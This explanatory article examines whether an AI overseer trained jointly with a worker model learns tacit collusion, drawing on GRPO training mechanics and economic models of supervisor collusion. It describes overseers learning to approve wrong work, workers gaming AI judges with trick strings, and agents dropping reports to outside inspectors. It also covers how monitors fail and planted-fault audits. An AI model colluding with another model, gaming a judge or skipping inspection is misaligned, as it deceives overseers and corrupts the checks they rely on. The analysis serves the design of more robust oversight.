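# Can an AI overseer trained alongside the system it oversees learn to collude?

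## The arrangement: a worker, an overseer and a designer

An AI overseer is a model that judges the output of other AI models. For example, one language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes code or answers a question, and a second language model reads the result and decides whether it is good enough. The first model is the worker, and the second is the overseer, also called a judge, verifier, critic or reviewer. The designer is the person or company that sets the rewards and wants the judgments to be true. Sometimes a single model plays both worker and overseer.

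Training the worker and the overseer at the same time, called joint training, can lead to collusion. If the overseer gets more reward whenever it approves the work, training may teach it to approve work it should reject, and the worker then gets little extra reward for doing better. This is a form of collusion even if the two models never send each other a message.

### How training works, and why models judge models

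Most of this training is reinforcement learning. A model acts, for instance by writing an answer, and receives a number called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model's weights (the many numbers inside it that determine what it produces) so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. In a common version for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. The program takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer scores about 2.65, and training pushes the model strongly towards it. If seven of the eight earn 1, each of the seven scores only about 0.38. The formula doesn't account for why an answer earned its reward, so a correct proof and a trick that fooled the judge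 get the same push if they earn the same reward in the same group.

The best source of reward is ground truth, a check that neither model can influence, such as a known answer or an automated test of code. Many tasks have no such check. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of instructions with several requirements, where an answer can meet some and miss others and there is often no single reference answer.

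People could do the judging, but they are slow. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. Osmani proposes having the same tools sort through the incoming changes. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In that survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

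A model used as a reviewer may or may not become lenient, depending on whether its weights change while the worker trains and, if they do, what it is rewarded for.

### Four ways to tie the overseer to the worker

In the loosest arrangement, the overseer's weights stay frozen while the worker trains against it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a fixed AI judge as the only source of reward. One such judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems. The researchers first planted strings like this in the worker's earlier training data so that it would sometimes produce them. In 12 of the 33 runs with planted strings, the worker then learned to submit one of them instead of solving the problem. In all 12, the string it took up first was the one for which the worker's rate of producing it, multiplied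 by the judge's rate of accepting it, was highest. The worker learned to do this only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only answer in its group to earn any reward and so gets the large push described above. Without planting, the worker learned no such trick within 300 training steps. The result is therefore better evidence about which loophole a worker finds than about how often workers find one unaided.

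An overseer can also be trained, but only against ground truth. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, built a reviewer that reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software fault and answers yes or no. During reinforcement learning, it earned +1 when its verdict matched the test outcome and −1 otherwise, so it gained nothing from approval itself. Its false approval rate, the share of wrong work it approved, fell from about 85% before any of this training to about 36% at the end. The untrained model rejected only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts, even though it had no incentive to be lenient.

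Hu and Chong's reviewer learned from a fixed set of records, so the worker did not change while the reviewer trained. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a coder and a critic together. It runs the coder's programs and trains the critic to match the results. The critic's score counts towards the coder's reward only to the extent that it agrees with those results. Joint training therefore need not give the overseer an incentive to approve work uncritically.

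The overseer's reward is tied more closely to the worker's when it depends partly on approval of the work, or on how well the whole team does. In a mathematics experiment in *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a solver proposes a solution, a verifier accepts it or asks for another round, and both receive the same reward for the outcome. This shared objective rewards the verifier for a good result, not for a sound verdict as such. That is fairly safe here because the problems have known answers, so a wrong solution lowers the reward for both models. If the designer has no known answer and bases the reward on acceptance, both models gain from acceptance even when the solution is wrong. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) combines a team reward with a local one for each role. The coder's local reward depends 80% on the share of reference tests its program passes and 20% on whether the program compiles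 and runs.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case, a model trained to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, some of which the model hires as reviewers. Every agent's output receives the same collective reward. The share of organisations with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67% during training, though this does not show how many of the verdicts were right. Reporting to people outside the organisation fell in two of three test scenarios. In one of them, about taking control from a human committee, agents filed a concern with an independent inspector in every run early in training, but from the halfway point on they complained to anyone in at most 7% of runs. The agents still refused to take control. Zarov and colleagues suspect that outside reporting fell because it was not rewarded, but their experiments do not isolate this cause.

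Those nine agents also share one set of weights, so the same model produces the work and judges it. Dash and colleagues point out that a worker facing a fixed outside verifier can raise its reward only by producing outputs that the verifier already scores highly. A worker that is also the verifier can instead become more permissive. In the extreme, it approves every output, a failure they call always-yes collapse.

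Even when the worker and overseer share weights, the designer doesn't have to let the model grade its own work. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trains one model both to write and to judge code, and rewards a judgment only when it matches a known label. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also scores both roles against tests, but still warns that in naive versions the two roles "collude to maximize reward". In one of its examples, the generator drifts into submitting empty programs because the verifier can easily reject them correctly, which leaves the designer with accurate verdicts but no useful code. *V1* prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs of programs in which at least one is correct. So the ordering from loose to tight is rough, and the source of the overseer's reward probably matters at least as much as whose weights it uses.

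### One wrong program, several causes

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition of collusion among people and firms, in which several actors depart from the rules in a coordinated way and gain at the expense of others. Collusion is explicit when they meet or exchange messages, and tacit when they only observe and match each other's moves. For a worker and an overseer, collusion is behaviour that raises their rewards at the designer's expense and depends on both of them. It is tacit when they reach it without an agreement or message.

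This definition does not refer to intent or awareness. An overseer that approves a bad program by chance, and is rewarded for it, becomes slightly more likely to approve the next one, and a few thousand rounds of this are enough to form a habit. Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language model meant to coordinate or reached a high-reward state by chance. A definition based on behaviour and rewards avoids that question. *PROVE* (2026) uses "collusion" in the same way, for two agents that come to accept each other's work without verification or the evidence their rules require, and that both collect the reward.

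A false approval can have other causes, which need different fixes. Suppose a company asks a coding model for a function that counts the days between two dates. The model's function treats every fourth year as a leap year, but 2100 is not one, so the count is one day too high for any period that runs past February 2100. The reviewing model approves the function.

Perhaps the reviewer believes the same thing about leap years. This is shared error, in which the overseer has the same blind spot as the worker and misses the mistake without any incentive to do so. Changing the rewards of a frozen reviewer would have no effect. A test with a date in 2100 would catch the fault, and so might a reviewer with different blind spots, if the company can find one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same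 wrong answer. The rate was substantially higher for models that are individually accurate, and for models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as their capabilities rise. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another class of AI judge and found that they were wrong in largely the same places, including in each vendor's more expensive tier.

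Or perhaps the reviewer is frozen, and the worker has learned that programs which open with the comment "handles all leap years, including century years" tend to pass. This is one-sided gaming: the worker learns to win approval from an overseer that has not changed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum,

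score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias covers things like a weakness for long answers or for answers that vouch for themselves. Gaming means that the bias term grows, on average, as training goes on. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) turns this into a measurement by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers as the training judge. A fixed bias in either judge only shifts its curve by a constant, so a gap that widens during training points to gaming. The cure lies with the overseer, which the company can patch, replace or audit for holes before training begins.

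If the reviewer trains on ground truth alone, it loses a point for approving the date program, provided the tests include a date in 2100. If the tests stop at 2050, it gains a point and learns that the program is fine, so the company needs better tests.

Suppose the reviewer shares in a team reward that goes up when the company accepts a program, and the company accepts whatever the reviewer approves. Early in training, the reviewer sometimes detects the fault and sends the program back, which earns both models a low reward. Rounds in which it lets the fault pass earn both a high reward. After enough of these rounds, the reviewer learns to approve the faulty program, and the coder gains nothing by fixing its leap-year errors. This is tacit collusion. Among human supervisors, collusion might require a side payment, something of value given in return for a favourable report, but here the team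 reward already benefits the reviewer for approving. More training on calendar rules would not fix this, since the reviewer may still be able to spot the fault, so the company has to change what it rewards the reviewer for.

When one set of weights is used both to write answers and to judge them, the causes overlap, but Dash and colleagues distinguish two. They call shared error "correlated priors", meaning that the model may be overconfident when it judges the answers it finds easiest to write. They call the incentive "gradient coupling", because one update can raise the reward through better answers or through easier marking, and the training objective does not distinguish between them. They use independently labelled examples mainly to address the first problem, and a penalty on yes-votes for answers that failed the overall check to address the second.

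A designer can tell some of these causes apart by testing the overseer on a fixed set of wrong programs before and after training. If the false approval rate on that set rises, the overseer has changed, and one-sided gaming cannot be the only cause. The designer can also compare self-play, which tests a model with the partner it trained with, to cross-play, which tests it with a partner from a separate training run. A private convention between two models should fail in cross-play, whereas an overseer that has become lenient with everybody will be equally lenient in both.

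Another test for collusion is whether the rewards went up. In another experiment by Feng and colleagues, a verifier decided whether a team had enough evidence to answer a question or should search for more. Under one training method, the team stopped searching altogether, which Feng and colleagues blame on unstable training updates. This was not collusion, although it looked much like an overseer covering for its colleagues, because nobody gained. The team's average score was 28.0, compared with 43.8 under a corrected method.

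Evidence on when collusion arises comes from theory, experiments and observation. Theory can establish conditions, such as which rewards make a lenient overseer better off than a strict one, but only for models that behave as the theory assumes. Experimenters can identify a cause by changing one reward and keeping everything else the same, but they usually use small models and short tasks. Observation of human auditors, real markets and AI agents at work is more realistic but much harder to interpret. For example, an auditor who signs off bad accounts may be protecting a client, may be overworked or may have missed the problem.

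## Economic theory: when a supervisor gains by covering for the supervised

Since the 1980s, economists have studied overseers, such as foremen, auditors and government regulators, who have a reason not to report what they see. Their models usually have three parties. A principal (the designer, in the AI case) wants some work done, an agent (the worker) does it, and a supervisor (the overseer) watches the agent and reports to the principal. Economists use these models to work out how much it costs the principal to get true reports when the agent would gain from false ones.

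### Tirole's three-level hierarchy

The standard model was published by the economist Jean Tirole in 1986. As *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes it, the agent brings in revenue equal to its productivity plus its effort. Productivity is high or low by luck, and the agent learns which before deciding how hard to work. The principal sees only the total revenue. A productive agent can therefore slack off, bring in what an unproductive agent would, and blame bad luck. To prevent this, the principal has to pay a productive agent enough extra to make hard work as attractive as slacking. Economists call this extra pay an information rent, because the agent earns it only by knowing something the principal doesn't.

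The principal can hire a supervisor, who sometimes learns the agent's true productivity, with proof, and sometimes learns nothing. Tirole assumes that this proof is "hard" information, meaning that the principal can check it, so the supervisor can't forge it. The supervisor can therefore lie only by hiding the proof and claiming to have found nothing.

An honest supervisor works for a fixed salary and reports whatever evidence it finds. Whenever there is proof of high productivity, the principal stops paying the rent. But a fixed salary gives the supervisor no reason to refuse money for keeping quiet, even though it gives no reason to lie either. If the rent is 10, the agent loses 10 when the proof comes out, so it would pay up to 10 to have it hidden. If the agent pays the supervisor 7 and keeps 3, both are better off than under an honest report, at the principal's expense. How they split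 the 10 depends on who bargains harder and makes no difference to the principal. Tirole assumes that the two can make such a deal, that both keep to it, and that the principal can't see it.

The payment usually takes the form of favours rather than cash, which is risky to hand over and easy to use as evidence. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an earlier version of the theory, lists some of these favours. Workers refrain from stirring up unrest in the shop of a foreman who covers for them. Defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. Such favours are worth less to the supervisor than what the giver gives up to provide them. In a related model of a firm and the agency that regulates it, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) assumes that the firm has to spend more than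 a dollar to give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit.

Write k for the share of a side payment that survives the cost and risk of making it. If the firm spends 1 + λ dollars for each dollar that arrives, k is 1/(1 + λ). An agent with a stake S in hiding the proof will pay any amount T below S. A supervisor who would earn a reward R for reporting the proof will accept if kT is more than R. There is a T that satisfies both whenever R is less than kS, so the principal can rule out a deal only by setting

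R ≥ k × S.

A contract that meets this condition is collusion-proof. The principal has to match only the part of the agent's stake that could reach the supervisor.

In these models the principal loses nothing by using only collusion-proof contracts, because for any contract that leads to bribes there is another that prevents them and does at least as well. *Moral Hazard*, a set of lecture notes on contract theory, points out that this argument can fail when the principal doesn't know how easily a given supervisor can take a bribe. It may then be cheaper to allow a few bribes than to pay every supervisor enough to prevent them all.

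### What a truthful report costs

The same lecture notes contain a simpler version of the model that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose the agent's costs are low half the time. The principal can't tell when, so it always pays enough to cover high costs, and a low-cost agent keeps the difference of 10. A supervisor finds proof of low costs in half of the low-cost cases, or a quarter of all cases. The principal's expected costs, excluding the supervisor's basic salary, are as follows.

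| Arrangement | Expected rent to agent | Expected reward to supervisor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Honest supervisor | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Corruptible supervisor, k = 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Corruptible supervisor, k = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

In the third row the reward for proof has to be at least 6, and the principal pays it a quarter of the time. The total is always 2.5 + 2.5k, so supervision saves 2.5(1 − k). This saving is also the highest basic salary worth paying the supervisor. It is 2.5 for an honest supervisor and 1 when k is 0.6. It falls to zero when k is 1, because the supervisor then receives the full value of a bribe and the principal has to offer at least the agent's entire stake.

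That last result assumes that the supervisor never earns less than the basic salary. If the principal could cut the salary by 1.5 and still pay the reward of 6, the supervisor would earn the same on average and have the same incentive to report, and the principal's total cost would return to 2.5. Laffont and Tirole rule this out by requiring that the agency always receive at least its normal income. In Tirole's 1986 model, the obstacle is the supervisor's dislike of risk. Mookherjee explains that a supervisor who doesn't mind risk can in effect buy the firm from the principal, and collusion then costs the principal nothing. If the supervisor strongly dislikes risk, the principal must compensate them for an income that depends on whether proof turns up.

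### Lowering the stake

The other way to satisfy the condition is to make S smaller. Laffont and Tirole work out where the stake comes from. Their firm can cut its costs through effort, and an efficient firm can match an inefficient one's results with less of it. The effort it saves is its rent. If e is the effort the principal asks of an inefficient firm, ψ(e) is what that effort costs the firm, and Δ is the efficient firm's head start, the stake is

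S = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ).

Suppose the agent in the example makes six units of a product, and each unit of effort lowers the cost of each unit of product by 1. Each further unit of effort is harder than the last, so let ψ(e) be e²/2, and let the low-cost agent need two fewer units of effort for the same result. If the principal asks a high-cost agent for six units of effort, it has to pay 18. A low-cost agent needs only four, which cost it 8, and keeps the other 10. If the principal asks for five units instead, it pays 12.5, the low-cost agent's effort costs 4.5, and the stake drops to 8.

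This leaves the principal with a loss, because a high-cost agent now works less hard, which adds 6 to production costs but reduces the payment for effort by only 5.5. The more a unit of stake costs the principal, the more of this loss is worth accepting. In the example, the best target is 5 − k units of effort, with k = 0 for an honest supervisor. So the principal asks for 5 units with an honest supervisor, 4.4 when k is 0.6, and 4 when k is 1, the same as with no supervisor.

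Laffont and Tirole reach the same conclusion in general. The threat of collusion leads the principal to offer weaker incentives for cutting costs, and the efficient firm ends up with a smaller rent than if the agency were incorruptible. The principal is worse off even though no one pays a bribe. They call visible collusion only the "tip of the iceberg"; the rest is the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it. Observational evidence is therefore hard to interpret, since an organisation with no corruption cases may be giving up a lot to prevent them.

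Sometimes the principal can make the agent want the evidence revealed. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) finds that when a supervisor monitors the agent's effort and the evidence is hard, the possibility of collusion adds no cost for the principal. A plausible intuition is that the principal can pay the agent extra when there is proof of hard work, so the agent has no reason to pay anyone to hide it. In Tirole's model, by contrast, the damaging evidence is about the agent's productivity, which the agent would rather keep secret.

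### Reports that nobody can verify

Much of what supervisors know can't be proved to others. A foreman may be fairly sure that a worker could do more but have no way to show it. Economists call such information soft, and a supervisor who has it can report anything.

In Tirole's 1985 paper, a production engineer samples a worker's output, counts the faulty pieces and reports the number to the principal, who sees only that the pieces arrived. The engineer can forge the count. If secret payments are possible, the engineer and the worker do best by choosing whichever report brings in the most money and splitting it, so the principal has no reason to hire the engineer. Tirole adds that this is an extreme case. If the principal later observes something related to true quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that, and supervision becomes useful again.

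Later results are more favorable to hiring a supervisor. Baliga, in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, shows that it can be worthwhile even when the information is soft and all three parties can collude. That result depends on side deals being costly to make. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, derive the cost of a side deal from what the two sides don't know about each other. In their model, the supervisor has a rough idea of the agent's costs. The agent knows what that idea is, but only the agent knows the actual costs.

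Suppose the supervisor thinks the agent is "probably low-cost", and is right three times in four when it thinks so. If it reports this, the principal offers worse terms, and a low-cost agent earns 2 less than it would after the opposite report. The pair could therefore gain 2 by lying. To counter this, the principal attaches a bet to the report "probably low-cost". The supervisor receives 2 if the agent turns out to be low-cost and pays 6 if it turns out to be high-cost. The agent reveals which it is by the contract it picks. Because the supervisor is right three times in four, the bet is worth nothing on average and so costs the principal nothing on average.

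The supervisor and agent might try to avoid the charge of 6 by switching the report whenever the agent is high-cost, which would save them 1.5 on average. But the supervisor has to offer the deal before knowing the agent's costs, and a low-cost agent could then gain 2 by posing as a high-cost one. To keep a low-cost agent truthful, the supervisor must pay it 2 more. The agent is low-cost three times in four, so this extra pay averages 1.5 and cancels the saving.

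All this depends on the supervisor being unsure of the agent's costs. If the supervisor knows them exactly, it doesn't have to pay the agent to reveal them, so the two behave like a single firm and soft reports become worthless to the principal. The reports are also worthless if the supervisor's hunch is no better than chance. The principal does best with a supervisor whose accuracy is between these extremes, and near perfect accuracy, any further improvement makes the principal worse off. The supervisor's attitude to risk matters here too. A cautious supervisor wants compensation for taking the bet, so the principal makes the bet smaller and relies less on the hunch. In the limit of extreme caution, the principal ignores the hunch altogether.

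von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020), in *Sweet Lemons*, take this idea to its conclusion. Their principal designs a mechanism that creates new private information between supervisor and agent, which breaks up the side deal. Anything the principal could achieve if the supervisor's signal were public, it can then achieve despite collusion, without paying the supervisor a premium. That is a strong result. It needs a principal who can control quite precisely who knows what.

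Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also find that, in their model, a principal who fears collusion does as well by delegating as by dealing with the agent directly. Under delegation, the principal pays only the supervisor, who hires and pays the agent. The two are equivalent because the principal fights collusion by keeping the agent's fallback position low, and a supervisor spending its own money does this anyway. This result isn't very robust. They note that dealing directly is better if side contracts are hard to enforce or if enough supervisors are honest. They also cite work by Celik in which direct dealing is strictly better under a different assumption about what the supervisor observes.

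### Deals made before anyone looks

So far the supervisor has always inspected the agent and then decided what to do with the result. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to a deal made before the inspection, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor, so the supervisor never has any proof to hide.

In this version, the early deal is attractive because inspection costs the supervisor something. Suppose an inspection costs 0.5 in the earlier example, where k = 0.6 and the reward for proof is 6. A low-cost agent expects to lose 10 half the time if inspected, so it would pay up to 5 to avoid an inspection, of which the supervisor would receive 3. If only low-cost agents make such offers, a supervisor who refuses and inspects has an even chance of earning 6, which is worth 2.5 after the cost of inspection, so the supervisor takes the money. To prevent this, the principal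 has to raise the reward from 6 to 7.

The increase equals the cost of inspecting divided by the chance of finding proof. It is therefore small when inspection is cheap and usually finds proof, which fits Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that the principal can ignore early deals in those conditions. Otherwise, they find, the principal has to widen the gap between what it pays for an empty report and what it pays for evidence. Early deals may be the more natural worry with an AI reviewer, because a reviewer that has stopped reading the code doesn't need to conceal any faults.

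### Checking the supervisor

Another response is to have someone else check the supervisor. In 1993, Kofman and Lawarrée extended Tirole's model to include an internal auditor, who may collude with the workers, and an external auditor, who cross-checks the internal auditor's reports. The second check makes the workers' gain from a cover-up less certain, which lowers the bribe worth paying, and creates a chance to punish the internal auditor.

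In the running example, suppose an external auditor rechecks a quarter of all empty reports, always finds any hidden proof, and triggers a fine of 6 for the supervisor when it does. The agent then keeps its 10 only three times in four, which lowers the bribe's average value to the supervisor from 6 to 4.5. The expected fine takes off another 1.5, so the reward for proof can fall from 6 to 3. Since three quarters of all reports are empty, the auditor checks about 19% of cases, and hiring it is worthwhile if each check costs less than 4.

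This works because the external auditor is honest. If the agent can bribe that auditor too, the principal has the same problem one level up, and Tirole remarks that a special police corps to check the police "does not solve everything". Adding layers can also make collusion harder to deter. Mookherjee describes a model by Datta in which the risk of inconsistent audit reports at successive levels deters collusion. Inconsistencies become less likely as the hierarchy grows, so the deterrent weakens. In a model by Tsumagari, supervisors at the same level have overlapping areas and check one another, and collusion doesn't limit the size of the firm in this way.

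Opposite interests in general are also not enough for a second party to offset the first. Laffont and Tirole add a group of environmentalists who want the regulated firm to produce and pollute less. A poorly informed principal orders less output from an inefficient firm, which suits the environmentalists, and pays more to an efficient one, which suits the firm. Both groups therefore gain when the agency hides information, though in different circumstances. The principal has to outbid them both, and the more powerful the environmentalists are, the larger the firm's rent. Consumers who want high output have no influence in the model because they prefer disclosure. Before adding a second reviewer to offset the first, a designer should ask whether the second gains from disclosure of the particular fact that the first would hide.

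A planted test doesn't require a second auditor. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) addresses the problem that when everybody works as they should, a monitor who never looks and always reports "no fault" is never wrong. The principal can't reward the monitor for catching faults that don't occur. In Rahman's solution, the principal secretly tells the worker to shirk now and then, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Police forces have run a similar test, in which internal officers dropped wallets containing money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether they returned all the money.

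Suppose looking costs the monitor 1 and the principal plants a fault in one job out of ten. A bonus of 10 for each planted fault the monitor reports just covers the cost of looking. The principal also has to fine false alarms, by a little over 1 each, or the monitor could collect every bonus by always reporting a fault. If the principal plants fewer faults and raises the bonus to match, the worker does the right thing nearly always and the monitor still has to look.

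Planted tests work against laziness and against early deals like those in Bac and Kucuksenel's model, but they must be kept secret from the monitor. A worker ordered to shirk could tip off the monitor, who would then collect the bonus without checking anything else. Designers of AI systems can avoid this by putting a faulty program into the reviewer's queue themselves, without telling the worker. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. If the reviewer can tell them apart, training could make it strict only with the planted programs.

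### From side payments to shared rewards

Trained models have no money to pass to each other and sign no side contracts, but a shared reward can replace the side payment, as in the leap-year example. The worker gives up nothing, and none of the reward is lost in transfer. In Tirole's setting, an agent with a stake of 10 can offer the supervisor at most 10, of which the supervisor might receive 6. With a shared reward, the worker gets its 10 and the overseer also gets 10. A reward for sound verdicts has to outweigh the overseer's 10, so much depends on how the designer weights approval against accuracy.

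The shared reward also removes the need for what is probably the weakest assumption in the economics, that supervisor and agent trust each other to honour a bargain no court will enforce. Most authors assume this trust because the two deal with each other over a long period, a justification Mookherjee calls "handwaving". When the designer's own training program delivers the reward, nobody has to keep a promise. This weakens one of the classic remedies. Tirole's 1985 paper recommends keeping relationships short, for example by rotating supervisors, so that the trust a side deal requires doesn't develop. But a reviewer that gets more reward for every approval has a reason to be lenient even with a stranger.

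In other respects the designer is better off than the principal. A reward in training is only a number, so the designer can set the reward for a proven fault at 6 or 600 without spending more. The designer also doesn't need to offer a minimum salary to keep the model from quitting. In GRPO, adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because the formula subtracts the group's average. It should therefore be easy to make the reward for evidence large enough to meet Tirole's condition.

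However, the designer can only do this for evidence it can check. If a reviewer names two dates in 2100 between which the program miscounts, that is hard evidence, because the designer can run the program on those dates. A score of four out of ten is soft information. If the designer rewards low scores without any check, the reviewer can learn to give low scores to everything. Kessler's result suggests also rewarding the worker only when the reviewer can produce a checkable demonstration that the work is right. The worker would then gain from an inspection. Many tasks have no such demonstration, and those tend to be the ones people wanted an AI judge for.

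A principal can lower an agent's stake by offering weaker incentives, but halving every reward in a GRPO group has no effect, because the formula also divides by the group's standard deviation. The designer would have to change what earns the reward, or add a reward from another source.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that soft reports are worthless once the supervisor knows everything the agent knows. A single model that judges its own answers may come close to this. The parallel is loose, since a model that reads an answer doesn't necessarily have access to whatever led it to write that answer. Still, it is a reason, separate from the problem of shared blind spots, to prefer a reviewer that has different information from the worker.

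The biggest difference from an AI in training is that the supervisor in these economic models works out the best deal available and takes it. The AI can't learn from a deal it has never tried, just as Lyu and colleagues' worker learned only tricks that the researchers had planted. So when a reward scheme fails Tirole's condition, collusion is profitable, but training may not lead to it. A scheme can also meet the condition and still produce a lenient overseer, if the overseer reports faults so rarely early in training that it hardly ever receives the reward for doing so.

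## Theory of joint training: what a shared reward teaches the overseer

An overseer learns more easily from a reward for approval than from the side deals in the economic models, because nearly every untrained overseer approves some bad work by mistake and so receives the reward early in training.

### A small weight on approval

A hypothetical example shows how little shared reward it takes to bias an overseer toward approval. An overseer approves or rejects a piece of work. It earns 1 − w for a correct verdict and w for any approval, whether or not the work is right. When w is 0, the overseer is rewarded only for accuracy.

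Suppose that, given everything the overseer can see, the work is right with probability q. On average, approving it earns (1 − w)q + w, and rejecting it earns (1 − w)(1 − q). Approval therefore earns more whenever

q > (1 − 2w) / (2(1 − w)).

When w is 0, the overseer approves work that is more likely right than wrong. When w is 0.25, it approves any work with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. When w is 0.5, it approves everything.

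The next version of the example adds a worker that earns a reward of 1 for each approval. Careful work is right 90% of the time but reduces the worker's reward by 0.2, perhaps through a penalty on long answers. Careless work has no such penalty and is right 40% of the time. The overseer can tell careful work from careless work, but not whether a particular piece is right.

| Weight on approval, w | Overseer approves when q exceeds | Verdict on careless work | Worker's best choice | Share of work that is right |
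|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | reject | careful | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | reject | careful | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | approve | careless | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0 | approve | careless | 40% |

At w = 0.25, approving careless work earns the overseer 0.55 on average and rejecting it earns 0.45, so training teaches it to approve. The worker then earns 1 for careless work and 0.8 for careful work, so training teaches it to be careless. Neither model needs information about the other for this to happen. The switch happens at w = 1/6, where the threshold reaches 0.4. It is abrupt because this worker can only be careful or careless; with many levels of care, quality would probably decline more gradually.

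A designer who measured the false approval rate on the worker's own output would miss the change. The overseer can't pick out the wrong pieces, so it approves all of them at both w = 0 and w = 0.25. Only its treatment of careless work differs, and the worker produces none at w = 0. A fixed test set would show the change only if it included careless work.

The overseer also ends up worse off. At w = 0.25 it earns 0.925 while the worker is careful and 0.55 once the worker is careless. It would do better to keep rejecting careless work until the worker became careful again, much as some pricing algorithms learn to punish a rival's price cut. But ordinary training credits a verdict only with its immediate reward, not with its effect on the worker's later habits. So the overseer here resembles a supervisor who can't keep enforcing a standard more than a partner in a scheme that benefits both.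 If both models instead receive one shared reward, approval minus the effort the work takes, careless work raises that reward from 0.8 to 1 for both, which is collusion in the full sense.

An overseer that knew whether each piece was right would reject every wrong one at any w below 0.5, so leniency should appear first on work the overseer is unsure about. A weight on approval also gives the overseer less reason to become sure. Suppose 60% of the work is right and a close reading always shows whether a piece is right. Reading closely then raises the overseer's average reward per piece by 0.4 × (1 − 2w) over approving everything unread, which is 0.4 at w = 0, 0.2 at w = 0.25 and nothing at w = 0.5. If the effort of reading a piece subtracts 0.25 from the reward, the overseer stops reading once w passes about 0.19. It then skips the inspection without the payment that Bac and Kucuksenel's supervisor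 needed.

The training method can also move the threshold. Suppose w is 0.25 and a GRPO group consists of eight verdicts on the same careless piece. If the piece is right, approving earns 1 more than rejecting; if it is wrong, rejecting earns 0.5 more than approving. Over ten pieces, four of them right, approval's total advantage is 4 × 1 and rejection's is 6 × 0.5, which would favour approval. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of each gap and keeps only its direction. Training then favours rejection by six to four, and the overseer stays strict on careless work at any w below 0.5. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) describes the same loss of the gap's size in a related kind of training. This protection is accidental, and something close to the original threshold returns if the group contains eight different pieces of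 work, as when a team attempts a problem eight times, or if the designer uses a variant of GRPO without the division.

### What the gradient pushes towards

The incentive also follows from how training changes weights, even if we assume nothing about what the overseer believes. Let J(θ, φ) be the share of the worker's answers that the overseer approves, where θ is the worker's weights and φ is the overseer's. Training estimates the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest, and moves the weights that way.

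Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer. The worker gives the right one with probability p. The overseer approves the right answer with probability a and the wrong one with probability b, its false approval rate. Then

J = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Let p be 0.3, a be 0.8 and b be 0.4, so J is 0.52. The worker's weights affect only p, and raising p by one percentage point raises J by a − b = 0.4 percentage points. So training the worker alone pushes it towards right answers as long as the overseer approves right answers more often than wrong ones, even if the overseer is as lenient as this one.

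The overseer's weights affect only a and b. Raising b by one point raises J by 1 − p, or 0.7 points, which is the biggest gain available to either model. The worse the worker is, the more the overseer gains by approving wrong answers. If b rises to 0.8 before the worker has improved much, J is 0.8, most of the answers are still wrong, and a − b, which pushes the worker towards right answers, has fallen to zero. How fast each quantity moves depends on how easily the weights can change it, so the example shows only the direction of the push.

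Giving the overseer its own weights doesn't remove this push. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that learners with separate weights and a common reward make the same updates at every step as a single learner that controls all of them. This holds because one learner's weights don't enter into the probabilities of another's actions, so each can compute its part of the gradient alone. The proof requires only that the learners learn at the same time.

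With one set of weights for both roles, the two effects add up in a single update. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, give the general formula for a reward r that depends on the weights in training:

gradient of J = average of [ r × (gradient of the answer's log-probability) + gradient of r ].

The first term makes highly scored answers more likely, and the second changes how answers are scored. Standard training programs leave out the second term because they treat the reward as coming from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues keep it because they are training a judge to give numerical scores. Their main reward is minus the squared distance between the judge's score and the known correct score, so if the correct score is 5, the second term pulls a 4 upwards and a 6 downwards. If the designer replaced that reward with the judge's own score, the same term would pull every score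 upwards. This is the gradient coupling that Dash and colleagues warn about, and in their experiments a model that graded itself without safeguards got worse at its task.

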